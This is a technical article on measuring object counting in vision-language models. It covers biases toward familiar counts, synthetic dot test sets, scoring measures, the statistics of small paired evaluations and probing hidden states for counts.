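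Patch borders, which can divide an object between two or more patches, are a more doubtful cause of errors. Le and colleagues expected them to lower accuracy, most of all at the corner where four patches meet, but average accuracy over the ten models was lowest for small objects in the middle of a patch. It was 39.1 percent there, 43.4 percent on vertical borders, 42.1 percent on horizontal borders, and 45.5 percent on corners. Individual models varied. InternVL3-8B's accuracy rose from 13.2 percent in the middle to 35.5 percent on corners, while Phi-4 Multimodal's fell from 71.4 to 61.6 percent. The models also resize and cut images differently, so an object centred in a patch for one model may lie on a border for another.

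Size and crowding mattered more. Average accuracy was 53.0 percent with circles two and a half patches wide, and between 10.9 and 28.2 percent in the layouts where objects touched or nearly touched. For most models, placing objects close together without touching doesn't seem to reduce accuracy. Alghisi and colleagues kept every object in its own grid cell and found that five of their seven models did better with objects bunched together than spread out. The 10-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 was an exception, scoring 59.8 percent with bunched objects and 77.6 percent with scattered ones.

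### Familiar things with an unfamiliar count

The most serious problem is that many things have a usual number of parts. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) changed that number in images of well-known subjects. They gave birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, added a stripe to the Adidas logo, removed stars from flags and added rows to chessboards. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", using two wordings and three image sizes. They tested five commercial models from early 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

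All five models answered every question correctly on a check set of 66 unaltered pictures. On the altered animals, their average accuracy was 2.12 percent. Across all seven kinds of picture, it was 17.05 percent, and 75.70 percent of the answers were the familiar ones. The 17.05 percent figure somewhat overstates how well the models did, because one of the seven kinds is optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, where they scored 50.9 percent, about what guessing would give. On the other six kinds, they averaged 11.4 percent.

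Some of these errors occur because the models can't make out small details. Accuracy was 0.44 percent for logos on cars and 17.57 percent for logos on shoes, which appear larger in the picture. But failing to make out the legs wouldn't explain why a model gives the familiar number so consistently. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from the pictures, accuracy rose to 38.14 percent and the share of familiar answers fell to 35.12 percent. Writing the subject's name into the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Both results fit the idea that recognizing the subject triggers the familiar number. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the details in the image, helped very little.

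The researchers also drew grids with a pattern that no model could have seen in training. The number of marks per cell followed a regular rule except in one cell, and the models had to say how many marks that cell contained. They answered correctly 22.44 percent of the time and gave the number predicted by the rule 43.45 percent of the time. A misleading expectation can therefore come from the rest of the picture as well as from training.

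Like large commercial systems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL tested by Zhou and colleagues and the 8-billion-parameter models tested by Ding and colleagues gave the usual number of legs for most altered animals. But a model could score well on the altered pictures without counting. Of the 91 animals in Vo and colleagues' set, 68 are mammals with five legs, so a program that always answers "five" would score about 75 percent. The set is good for detecting familiar answers, but a high score means little unless the model is also tested on the unaltered originals.

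### Building a set of questions

A small set of test images can avoid most of these problems. For the 256-million-parameter SmolVLM, each image could be a white canvas of 512 by 512 pixels. Each of the model's 64 image tokens then stands for a region of 64 by 64 pixels, so the canvas can be divided into 64 cells of that size, each with at most one black dot at its centre. A dot 40 pixels wide fits within one token's region and is two and a half patches across, the size at which models did better in CountingTricks. This works only if the software passes the picture to the encoder at its original size. Some packages enlarge the picture or cut it into tiles first, so it helps to check this before drawing the images.

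Making the pictures in series gives equal numbers of each count and pairs that differ by one dot. Each series uses nine randomly chosen cells in a random order. The first picture has a dot in the first cell, the second has dots in the first two, and so on up to nine. Ten series give 90 pictures, ten for each count, and 80 neighbouring pairs in which one dot is the only difference. The order is random because if the cells were filled from left to right, the position of the last dot would reveal the count.

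Alghisi and colleagues built their set on the same principle, adding one object at a time on a 9 by 9 grid. They made 81 pictures for each count from one to nine, then repeated them with the same positions for each of 24 kinds of object (four shapes in six colours), for a total of 17,496 pictures. Comparing these versions showed that shape matters more than colour. Averaged over the models, counting accuracy was more than 8 points higher for circles than for squares.

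The pairs allow a stricter score that gives a model credit only when it answers correctly for both pictures. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Pictures from one series share a layout, so they are not independent evidence. The section "What a few dozen questions can establish" covers the consequences.

When all the dots are the same size, the total black area grows with the count, so a model could respond to area instead of number. A second version of each picture can keep the total area constant by making the dots smaller as their number grows. For example, a single dot 60 pixels wide covers the same area as nine dots that are each 20 pixels wide. A model could infer the count from dot size in this version but not in the original, so a model that does well on both can't be relying on just one of these cues. CountingTricks includes layouts with mixed sizes, which weaken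 the link between area and number. Average accuracy on these layouts was 4 to 8 points lower than on layouts with equal sizes at the same positions. Some of that drop may be because the smaller objects are harder to see.

Each picture should then go to the model with several wordings of the question, such as "How many dots?", "Count the dots." and "How many black circles are there?", each followed by a request for a number only. Reporting the score for every wording is better than picking the best. The prompts should contain no list of options and no sample number. If a model needs an example to get the format right, the number in it should change from question to question. Le and colleagues also describe prompts that suggest a count one or two away from the correct one. These would measure how far the text can shift the answer, but the researchers report no separate scores for them.

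Generated shapes look unlike most training images, so the test also needs a set of natural pictures. Alghisi and colleagues took 480 test photographs from PixMo-Count, with equal numbers for each count from two to nine. The models ranked differently on the two sets. InternVL3-8B scored 52.3 percent on shapes and 67.1 percent on photographs, while LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 67.5 percent on shapes and 46.1 percent on photographs. Questions about natural pictures should ask for the number of dogs rather than the number of legs on a dog. If an image generator supplies the pictures, somebody has to count the objects by hand. When Vo and colleagues asked Gemini for an Audi with five rings, it often drew the usual four.

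Finally, for every set and every measure, the researcher works out what a program would score if it always gave the same answer, which takes almost no effort.

### Scoring the answers

Let $y_i$ be the true count for picture $i$, $p_i$ the model's answer, and $N$ the number of pictures. The three usual measures are exact accuracy, mean absolute error (MAE) and off-by-one accuracy (OBO):

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[p_i = y_i] \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |p_i - y_i| \qquad \text{OBO} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\,|p_i - y_i| \le 1\,\big]$$

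The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Che and colleagues define the measures this way and record an answer without a usable number as $-1$. Here are three invented models and ten invented pictures, two for each count from one to five:

| | | | | | | | | | | | Acc | MAE | OBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True count** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | | | |
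| **Model A** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 50% | 0.6 | 90% |
| **Model B** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 10 | "many" | 70% | 1.7 | 70% |
| **Always "three"** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 20% | 1.2 | 60% |

Model A's errors add up to 6 over ten pictures, so its MAE is 0.6. Its answers are almost all close, but only half are exactly right. Model B is exactly right more often, but three bad answers push its MAE above that of the program that always answers "three" without using the picture. That program gets 60 percent on off-by-one accuracy, because three of the five possible counts are within one of "three". With counts from one to ten, the best constant answer would get 30 percent.

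Off-by-one accuracy is useless for pictures with one altered part. If a picture shows a dog with five legs and the model answers "four", the measure counts that familiar answer as a success. Exact accuracy and the share of familiar answers are better measures for these pictures.

Some studies report relative error, the average of $|p_i - y_i| / y_i$. It treats an error of two among forty objects as minor, which seems reasonable, but it is undefined when the true count is zero. How a study handles unusable answers can also change the result a lot. Sengupta and colleagues tested a reasoning version of Qwen on one group of pictures with more than ten objects and got a usable number for 85 of 720. Their reported relative error of 0.114 covers only those 85.

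### Scores on generated pictures

Che and colleagues made three sets of pictures, with one to ten objects in each picture. SynDot has black dots 8 pixels wide on a white canvas of 336 by 336 pixels, each dot in the centre of its own grid cell. SynPoly has polygons with three to six sides in random colours. For SynReal, they used an image generator to make photorealistic pictures of cats, dogs, birds, cars, fish and people, and checked the pictures by hand. The last row of the table is calculated for a set in which every count is equally common.

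| Model | Set | Acc | MAE | OBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SynDot | 76.12% | 0.25 | 96.21% |
| | SynPoly | 53.74% | 0.94 | 82.27% |
| | SynReal | 73.48% | 0.79 | 91.01% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SynDot | 73.22% | 0.32 | 95.21% |
| | SynPoly | 70.34% | 0.52 | 94.02% |
| | SynReal | 88.79% | 0.15 | 98.88% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SynDot | 24.07% | 4.46 | 39.22% |
| | SynPoly | 33.30% | 1.65 | 56.71% |
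| | SynReal | 54.27% | 3.59 | 66.34% |
| Always "five" | equal counts | 10% | 2.5 | 30% |

The two Qwen models do far better than the constant answer on every measure, so the picture strongly influences their answers, and most of their wrong dot counts are off by one. LLaVA-1.5-7B beats the constant answer on exact accuracy for dots, but its average error is much larger, so many of its answers must have been far too high or contained no number. The position of the dots relative to the encoder's patches probably doesn't explain the low score. The patches are 14 by 14 pixels, so if SynDot's grid cells are 28 pixels wide, every dot lies on a corner where four patches meet. But in CountingTricks the same model did about as well on corners (17.8 percent) as in the middle of a patch (16.9 percent).

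Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA did better on realistic pictures than on plain dots, which the researchers attribute to the kind of images used in training. The dots are also only about a fortieth of the picture's width, and CountingTricks suggests that size has a large effect. A version of SynDot with bigger dots would help separate the two explanations. On the photographs in PixMo-Count, the two Qwen models each scored 58.8 percent and LLaVA scored 31.9 percent.

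Guo, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested counting of up to twenty objects in *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20*. Each picture in their set, VLMCountBench, has outlined triangles, squares or circles of equal size that don't overlap. The set has 200 prompts each for pictures with one, two and three kinds of shape. According to the abstract, models count reliably when there is only one kind, but the eight models got only 26 to 60 percent of those counts exactly right. With three kinds, they got 19 to 45 percent right. The five best models were usually close when there was one kind of shape, with relative errors of 0.04 to 0.07, which may be what "reliably" refers to. Kimi-VL-A3B, the smallest model, scored 29 percent with one kind of shape and 19 percent with three.

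Guo and colleagues also told the models to count the left half of the picture, then the right half, and add the results. Accuracy fell for seven of the eight models, from 60 to 47 percent for the best one. Telling the models to count one kind of shape at a time appeared to lower accuracy even more, with the best model at 35 percent. However, the researchers compare these figures with the scores for pictures of a single shape. If the new prompts were also used on pictures of several shapes, part of the drop comes from harder pictures.

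In CountingTricks, average accuracy over the 32 layouts ranged from 11.8 percent for LLaVA-1.5-7B to 50.5 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL reached 36.0 percent, compared with 24.0 percent for the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Sengupta and colleagues tested images with up to fifty objects and found that errors grew with the number of objects. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B on coloured backgrounds, the relative error was 0.039 for fewer than ten objects and 0.451 for forty to fifty.

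Unrelated objects in the picture usually made counting harder too. When Alghisi and colleagues asked models to count magenta circles and added red circles of the same size, accuracy fell by 23 points on average and by 36 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. InternVL3-8B lost only 2 points, and its accuracy rose by almost 8 when the added objects were small red stars. The researchers suggest that its training may have included crowded scenes.

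The newest model in any of these comparisons is Qwen3-VL-8B, tested in a paper from March 2026. The scores are for models from 2023 to 2025 and are weak evidence of what later models can do.

### Whether a model can bypass counting

Che and colleagues' claim holds up well for SynDot. A program that ignores the picture can't score more than 10 percent when each count appears equally often, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 76 percent. Language priors could not have produced that score. The model could still have been judging the amount of black instead of counting the dots, because all the dots in SynDot are the same size.

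The claim fails for familiar objects. The models in Vo and colleagues' study answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly but made mistakes when a bird had a third leg. Testing them only on the unaltered pictures would have suggested that they count legs perfectly. As in Ding and colleagues' experiment, the models could recognize the animal from the picture and recall its usual number of legs instead of counting.

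A bias toward particular numbers is a milder problem. It can't raise a model's accuracy above $1/n$ on a balanced set, but it does affect which pictures the model gets right. A model that answers "three" whenever it is unsure will seem to count three dots better than four, even if it sees both equally well. Reporting accuracy for each true count, along with how often the model gave each number, reveals the bias. If the model also answers "three" for most pictures of four and five dots, its high accuracy on pictures of three is not evidence that it can count them.

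## What a few dozen questions can establish

Hand-made question sets are often small, because someone has to find or draw each picture and check the count. Suppose a small model answers 20 counting questions about ordinary photographs, such as how many wheels a van has. It gets 14 right with the photographs and 9 right in a blind test, so the image contribution is 25 percentage points. A language prior can produce a blind score this high when the objects are familiar.

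The calculations below treat the 20 questions as a random sample from a larger supply. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, points out that without this assumption the difference on these questions is a fixed quantity, and there is nothing to test. If a script draws the pictures, the supply is everything the script could draw. If somebody picked the photographs by hand, the supply is less clear, and the results below probably understate the uncertainty.

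### The range around 14 out of 20

Let $\theta$ be the model's true accuracy over the whole supply and $\hat\theta = 14/20 = 0.7$ the observed one. From one sample of $N$ questions to the next, the observed accuracy varies with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/N}$. The textbook interval uses $\hat\theta$ in this formula because $\theta$ is unknown. It then extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side, since a normal distribution has 95 percent of its mass within that distance:

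$$\hat\theta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{N}} = 0.70 \pm 0.20$$

If the model gets all 20 right, $1-\hat\theta$ is zero, so the interval has zero width. It runs from 100 to 100 percent, as if 20 correct answers proved that the model never makes a mistake.

Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids this by keeping the unknown $\theta$ in the standard deviation. It contains every $\theta$ for which the observed accuracy lies within $z = 1.96$ standard deviations:

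$$(\hat\theta - \theta)^2 \le z^2\,\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{N}$$

Multiplying by $N$ and collecting the terms gives a quadratic in $\theta$:

$$(N+z^2)\,\theta^2 - (2N\hat\theta + z^2)\,\theta + N\hat\theta^2 \le 0$$

The two ends of the interval are its solutions:

$$\theta = \frac{2N\hat\theta + z^2 \pm z\sqrt{4N\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)+z^2}}{2(N+z^2)} = \frac{31.84 \pm 8.90}{47.68}$$

For a score of 14 out of 20, the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 48.1 to 85.5 percent. The score is compatible with a model that gets about half of such questions right and with one that gets five out of six. For 20 out of 20, the interval runs from 83.9 to 100 percent.

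A score of zero allows a more direct calculation. A model with accuracy $\theta$ gets all 20 questions wrong with probability $(1-\theta)^{20}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$\theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} = 0.139$$

A model that is right 13.9 percent of the time still has a one in twenty chance of scoring zero on 20 questions. That accuracy is a one-sided 95 percent limit, with the whole 5 percent error allowance on the upper side. The Clopper-Pearson interval extends the idea to other scores, with 2.5 percent on each side. Its lower limit is the accuracy at which a score at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5 percent probability, and its upper limit is the accuracy at which a score at least as low has that probability. For 14 out of 20, the interval runs from 45.7 to 88.1 percent, somewhat wider than Wilson's.

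### How often the intervals are right

A method for 95 percent intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value 95 percent of the time. The percentage that actually do is called the method's coverage. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured coverage by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and, for each, simulated 200 sets of answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). The textbook interval, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples, contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time even with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the observed answers many times, also fell short. Wilson's interval had coverage close to the stated level at all four sizes.

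The problem is worst near 0 and 100 percent. A model with a true accuracy of 95 percent answers all 20 questions correctly in 36 percent of samples, and each time the textbook interval has zero width and misses the true value. Across all samples, the textbook interval contains the true value 64 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues found both zero-width intervals and intervals that extended beyond 100 percent in real results from a 20-question test of tool use.

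They also recommend a Bayesian alternative. It starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. Seeing $S$ right answers and $N-S$ wrong ones multiplies the plausibility of each $\theta$ by $\theta^S(1-\theta)^{N-S}$, which produces a standard distribution:

$$\theta \mid \text{answers} \sim \text{Beta}(1+S,\; 1+N-S)$$

For 14 out of 20 this is Beta(15, 7), and its middle 95 percent runs from 47.8 to 85.4 percent, almost the same as Wilson's interval. The Bayesian method is more useful in complicated cases because it extends to grouped questions and gives a direct probability that one model is better than another.

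The Bayesian method did well in the main simulation partly because the true accuracies were drawn from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When the two distributions match, Bayesian intervals have the stated coverage on average by definition. Bowyer and colleagues reran the simulation with true accuracies concentrated in narrower ranges. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide for small sets, but the excess width shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. Their coverage generally stayed at or above that of the textbook interval.

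Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, defends the textbook approach and builds on it with formulas for grouped questions and for comparisons between models. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the approach works when its assumptions hold, but argue that it is hard to tell in advance how many questions are enough. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reached a similar result in separate simulations, where the textbook and simple bootstrap intervals did worst. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) adopted the Bayesian approach for repeated attempts at the same question.

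*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) is the closest thing to a published reply. Based on simulations, Arawjo supports using Wilson's interval for a single score and advises against the bootstrap below 100 questions, but disagrees with Bowyer and colleagues about how to compare two conditions on the same questions.

### Comparing the same questions with and without the image

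The intervals for 14 out of 20 and 9 out of 20 (25.8 to 65.8 percent) overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the image helped. Both scores come from the same questions, so it matters which questions changed. Suppose the answers break down like this:

| | Right without image | Wrong without image |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with image** | 7 | 7 |
| **Wrong with image** | 2 | 4 |

McNemar's test ignores the 11 questions with the same result in both conditions. If the image made no difference to accuracy, each of the other 9 would be equally likely to be right only with the image or right only without it, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 2, in either direction:

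$$p = 2 \cdot \frac{\binom{9}{7} + \binom{9}{8} + \binom{9}{9}}{2^9} = 2\cdot\frac{36+9+1}{512} = 0.18$$

A split this uneven would turn up in 18 percent of tests even if the image made no difference, so the evidence that it helped is weak. With the same proportions on 100 questions, the split would be 35 to 10 and the p-value would be 0.0002.

A single question can change whether a result is significant. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with an example that also has 20 items and 9 disagreements, but they split 8 to 1, which gives p = 0.039, below the usual threshold of 0.05. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) therefore warns that a significant comparison can depend on a handful of questions.

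The two totals alone don't determine the p-value. Scores of 14 and 9 could mean that the image corrected 5 answers and made none wrong (p = 0.06), corrected 11 and made 6 wrong (p = 0.33), or anything in between. None of these p-values is below 0.05. A difference can also be clear even when the intervals overlap. If the blind score were 6 out of 20, its interval would be 14.5 to 51.9 percent, which overlaps the interval of 48.1 to 85.5 percent for a score of 14. Yet if the image corrected 8 answers and made none wrong, the paired test would give p = 0.008. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports uncertainty of 15 to 25 points on its individual scores and compares its methods in pairs instead.

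An interval for the difference is more informative than a p-value. Score each question $+1$ if the model is right only with the image, $-1$ if it is right only without, and 0 otherwise. With $b$ questions of the first kind and $c$ of the second, the average is $(b-c)/N$. The squared scores average $(b+c)/N$, so the variance is $(b+c)/N - ((b-c)/N)^2$. The Bonett-Price interval adds 1 to both $b$ and $c$ and 2 to $N$, which prevents the width from becoming zero:

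$$\tilde\delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde b + \tilde c - \tilde\delta^2}{N+2}}, \qquad \tilde b = \frac{b+1}{N+2},\quad \tilde c = \frac{c+1}{N+2},\quad \tilde\delta = \tilde b - \tilde c$$

For $b=7$ and $c=2$, the interval runs from $-5$ to $+51$ points, so the image may not improve the model's accuracy at all, or it may raise it by about 50 points. With $b=35$ and $c=10$ out of 100 questions, the interval is 12 to 37 points.

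In Arawjo's simulations, this interval had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, and fewer false positives. Its coverage never fell below 90 percent. The Bayesian method also got worse beyond about 125 questions, possibly because it tries 10,000 random values and keeps those that fit the answers, and fewer fit well as the answers accumulate. For p-values, Arawjo recommends the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which is less cautious because it counts only half the probability of the observed split. It gives 0.11 in the example, so the conclusion is the same.

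### How many questions it takes

Power is the probability that a test gives p below 0.05 when there is a real difference of a stated size. If, across the full population of questions, adding the image changed 35 percent of answers from wrong to right and 10 percent from right to wrong, the true gain in accuracy would be 25 percentage points. With a sample of 20 questions, the exact McNemar test would have only 27 percent power to detect that gain.

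The required number of questions follows from the size of the standard error. A result is significant if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the true difference $\delta$ has to be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.80 in total. The standard error is $\sigma_D/\sqrt N$, where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the scores $+1$, 0 and $-1$. Setting $\delta = 2.80\,\sigma_D/\sqrt N$ and solving for $N$ gives the formula that Kotawala uses:

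$$N^{\star} = \frac{2.80^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{7.85 \times 0.3875}{0.0625} \approx 49$$

The exact test requires somewhat more questions. With the same 45 percent of disagreements, detecting a gain of 10 points takes about 350 questions, and detecting a gain of 5 points takes about 1,400. Kotawala found that some neighbouring models on a popular leaderboard differ by too little for even its 12,032 questions to separate them reliably.

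This calculation is for planning the next test. Kotawala warns against calculating power from the observed difference and then using it to argue that the result was true or false. For a single comparison, power calculated this way adds no information beyond the p-value.

Low power also distorts significant results. On 20 questions, the smallest difference that can reach p below 0.05 is a 6-to-0 split, or 30 points. If the true gain is 25 points, every significant result will overstate it.

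### No difference found, or a small difference shown

A p-value of 0.18 doesn't show that the image makes no difference. To show that a difference is small, a researcher chooses a margin before running the test, say 10 points either way, and checks whether the whole confidence interval falls inside it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes such limits in advance. The interval is usually 90 percent, because the procedure is equivalent to two one-sided tests at 5 percent each. In the example, the 90 percent interval is $-1$ to $+46$ points, which is far too wide for a 10-point margin.

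Twenty questions are too few to show that the difference is under 10 points. Even if the model gets exactly the same questions right in both conditions, the 90 percent Bonett-Price interval is $-10.6$ to $+10.6$ points. If the true difference is zero and the conditions disagree on 10 percent of the questions, about 86 questions give an 80 percent chance of showing this. If they disagree on 45 percent, it takes about 385.

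*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) shows how to report such cases. It compares an AI judge with human judges on groups of at most eight audio clips. In some groups, one judge caught five problems that the other missed and the reverse never happened, which gives p = 0.06. The paper reports these as differences it had too little data to confirm, not as evidence of agreement.

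### Several answers about one image

The previous section advised asking each question in several wordings. With five wordings for each of the 20 photographs, the researcher has 100 answers, but they are not 100 independent pieces of evidence. Suppose each answer has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two answers about the same photograph have correlation $\rho$. The sum of $m$ such answers has $m$ variance terms and $m(m-1)$ covariance terms, so the variance of their average is

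$$\frac{m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2}{m^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. If the wording never changes whether the model is right about a photograph, $\rho$ is 1, the design effect is 5, and the 100 answers carry as much information as 20 independent ones. Treating all 100 as independent would turn the split of 7 to 2 into 35 to 10 and lower the p-value from 0.18 to 0.0002, even though the extra answers add no evidence.

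Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a correlation of about 0.74 between versions of the same maths problem with different numbers. At that correlation, five wordings of each of 20 questions would give about as much information as 25 independent answers. Wordings of a visual question may be more or less correlated, so the correlation has to be estimated from the data. Qiu also compared scores on 100 problems from 100 templates with scores on 100 problems from only 10. With 10 templates, the standard deviation of the scores rose from 2.7 to 9.2 points, and ordinary 95 percent intervals contained the true score only 51 percent of the time.

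The simplest remedy is to give each photograph one result, such as whether the model answered most wordings correctly, and run the paired test on those results. *PriorProof* (2026) handles repeated presentations of the same item this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases. Resampling works poorly if there are few groups. When Qiu resampled the 10 templates, coverage reached only 85 percent. The 90 dot pictures described in the previous section come from ten series, so they have the same weakness. Drawing more series and using fewer pictures from each would help.

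Many models choose their words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different answers. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 twice on 18 flawed items that it should have rejected. The model rejected 9 the first time and 8 the second, but although the totals were similar, its verdict changed on 7 of the 18 items.

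Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation between questions (data noise) from the variation between answers to the same question (prediction noise). With $K$ answers to each of $N$ questions, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{data}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prediction}}}{K}\right)$$

Averaging reduces only the second term. If a model has a 70 percent chance of being right on every question, averaging ten answers per question reduces its standard error on 20 questions from 10.2 to 3.2 points. If it is always right on 70 percent of the questions and always wrong on the rest, the standard error stays at 10.2 points. In practice, the gain can be large. For two models near 50 percent on a set of 164 programming questions, Wang estimates that a difference must reach 11 points to be significant when the models are compared as separate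 samples. Pairing the questions and averaging many answers lowers the threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

Setting the model to always pick its most likely word removes nearly all prediction noise, but the uncertainty from having only 20 questions remains.

### Choosing after seeing the results

All these calculations assume that the researcher chose the questions and the comparison before seeing the answers. Suppose the researcher tries five independent sets of questions and reports the one with the lowest p-value. If the image makes no difference, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is up to $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23 percent. If the five sets are instead different wordings of the same questions about the same photographs, the results are correlated, so the chance is smaller but still above 5 percent.

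Selecting questions by their results can also make a model seem to improve when it hasn't. Suppose the model with a 70 percent chance of getting each question right is rerun on only the 6 questions it got wrong. On average, it will now get about 4 of them right. If the researcher changed the prompt between the runs, the new prompt will seem to have fixed most of the errors.

A written plan is the best protection against false findings when running many tests. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* fixed 28 of its 40 comparisons in writing before the main run and labeled the others exploratory. It then corrected for the number of tests with Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.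 The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies these corrections to every comparison made, including those the researcher might prefer not to report.

### Selected pairs and screened heads

Experiments that alter a model's hidden states can have even fewer usable questions. When researchers swap hidden states between two pictures, they often keep only pairs for which the model answers both pictures correctly, because a change from one right answer to another is easy to interpret. If accuracy is 40 percent and errors are independent, the model gets both right in $0.4 \times 0.4$, or 16 percent, of pairs. At that rate, only about 3 of 20 pairs remain, and researchers need about 125 pairs to keep 20.

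The remaining pairs also differ from the dropped ones. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time for one to three dots and 15 percent of the time for four to nine, which averages 40 percent. Only two of the eight neighbouring pairs, one-two and two-three, lie entirely in the easy range, but after selection they make up 87 percent of the data. An experiment on these pairs might show how the model recognizes very small numbers but not what happens when it fails at seven. Researchers can limit this problem by reporting how many pairs they dropped and at which counts, and by running the experiment separately on the failures.

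Testing many parts of the model creates another problem. The language model in Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 28 layers with 28 attention heads each, or 784 heads. If a researcher switches off each head in turn and tests for a change in the answers at a 5 percent error rate, about 39 heads will be flagged by chance even if none of them matters. If 60 heads are flagged, perhaps only about 20 of them matter, and the researcher can't tell which. Even the head with the largest measured effect may be a chance result, because the largest of 784 random effects is on average about 3.2 standard errors above zero.

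Dividing 0.05 by 784 gives a p-value limit of 0.000064 per head. A paired test on right and wrong answers needs at least 15 changes, all in the same direction, to meet that limit. With the 3 pairs left from 20, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25, so no head could pass even an uncorrected test. A more practical design uses one set of pictures to pick, say, the ten strongest heads and a fresh set to test them. The limit is then 0.005, and 9 changes in the same direction are enough to meet it. Arawjo favours the Romano-Wolf method for strongly correlated tests, as those on heads in the same layer may be, but only with 30 or more items.

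### What a small set does well

Twenty questions are enough to detect a large effect. If the image corrects 40 percent of a model's answers and makes none wrong, the exact test gives p below 0.05 in 87 percent of samples. If it corrects 60 percent, almost every sample gives p below 0.05. A model that reads dot pictures well should easily show an effect this large, since its score without the image would be close to 11 percent.

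Small sets are also good for finding mistakes in the experiment itself, such as software that silently drops the image. If a fault affects a share $f$ of the inputs, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 inputs is $1-(1-f)^{20}$. That is 88 percent for a fault that affects one input in ten, but 18 percent for one in a hundred. Reading all 20 answers takes a few minutes and also reveals refusals, badly formatted numbers and errors in the answer key.

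A single question can refute a claim that something always or never happens. For example, the claim that a model ignores images when counting is false if changing the picture changes the answer, provided the model gives the same answer each time an input is repeated. Supporting such a claim is much harder, because a model that answers all 20 questions in a sample correctly could still be wrong on 14 percent of the larger set they were drawn from.

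## Reading counts from hidden states

When a model gives the wrong number of dots in a picture, its hidden states may still contain the right number. To check, researchers save the hidden states while the model processes pictures and train a probe to predict the number of dots from the saved states.

### Training a probe

The 90 dot pictures described in "Counting questions as a test of vision" can serve as an example. They come in ten series, each growing from one dot to nine. In the 256-million-parameter SmolVLM, the language model has 30 layers and each hidden state is a list of 576 numbers. The researcher runs every picture through the model with the question "How many dots?" and saves the hidden state $h$ at the last position after one chosen layer. The most common probe is logistic regression, which has a weight vector $w_c$ and a constant $b_c$ for each count $c$ and picks the count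 with the highest score:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_{c}\,(w_c^\top h + b_c)$$

Training fits the weights and constants to the true counts and leaves the vision-language model unchanged.

With 72 training pictures and 576 numbers for each, a probe can almost always fit every label exactly, even if the labels are random, so it has to be tested on new pictures. Neighbouring pictures in a series differ by only one dot, so a random split would put near-copies of the test pictures into the training set. Using eight whole series for training and two for testing avoids this, but leaves only 18 test pictures. Even a perfect score on 18 pictures has a 95 percent Wilson interval that starts at 82 percent, so it is worth having the script draw many more series.

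Choosing the layer can also inflate the score. Random guessing gets 2 of the 18 pictures right on average. But if researchers try all 30 layers and report only the best score, that score will be 5 or more 72 percent of the time from guessing alone, assuming the layers are independent. They can avoid this by choosing the layer on a validation set and testing once on a third set.

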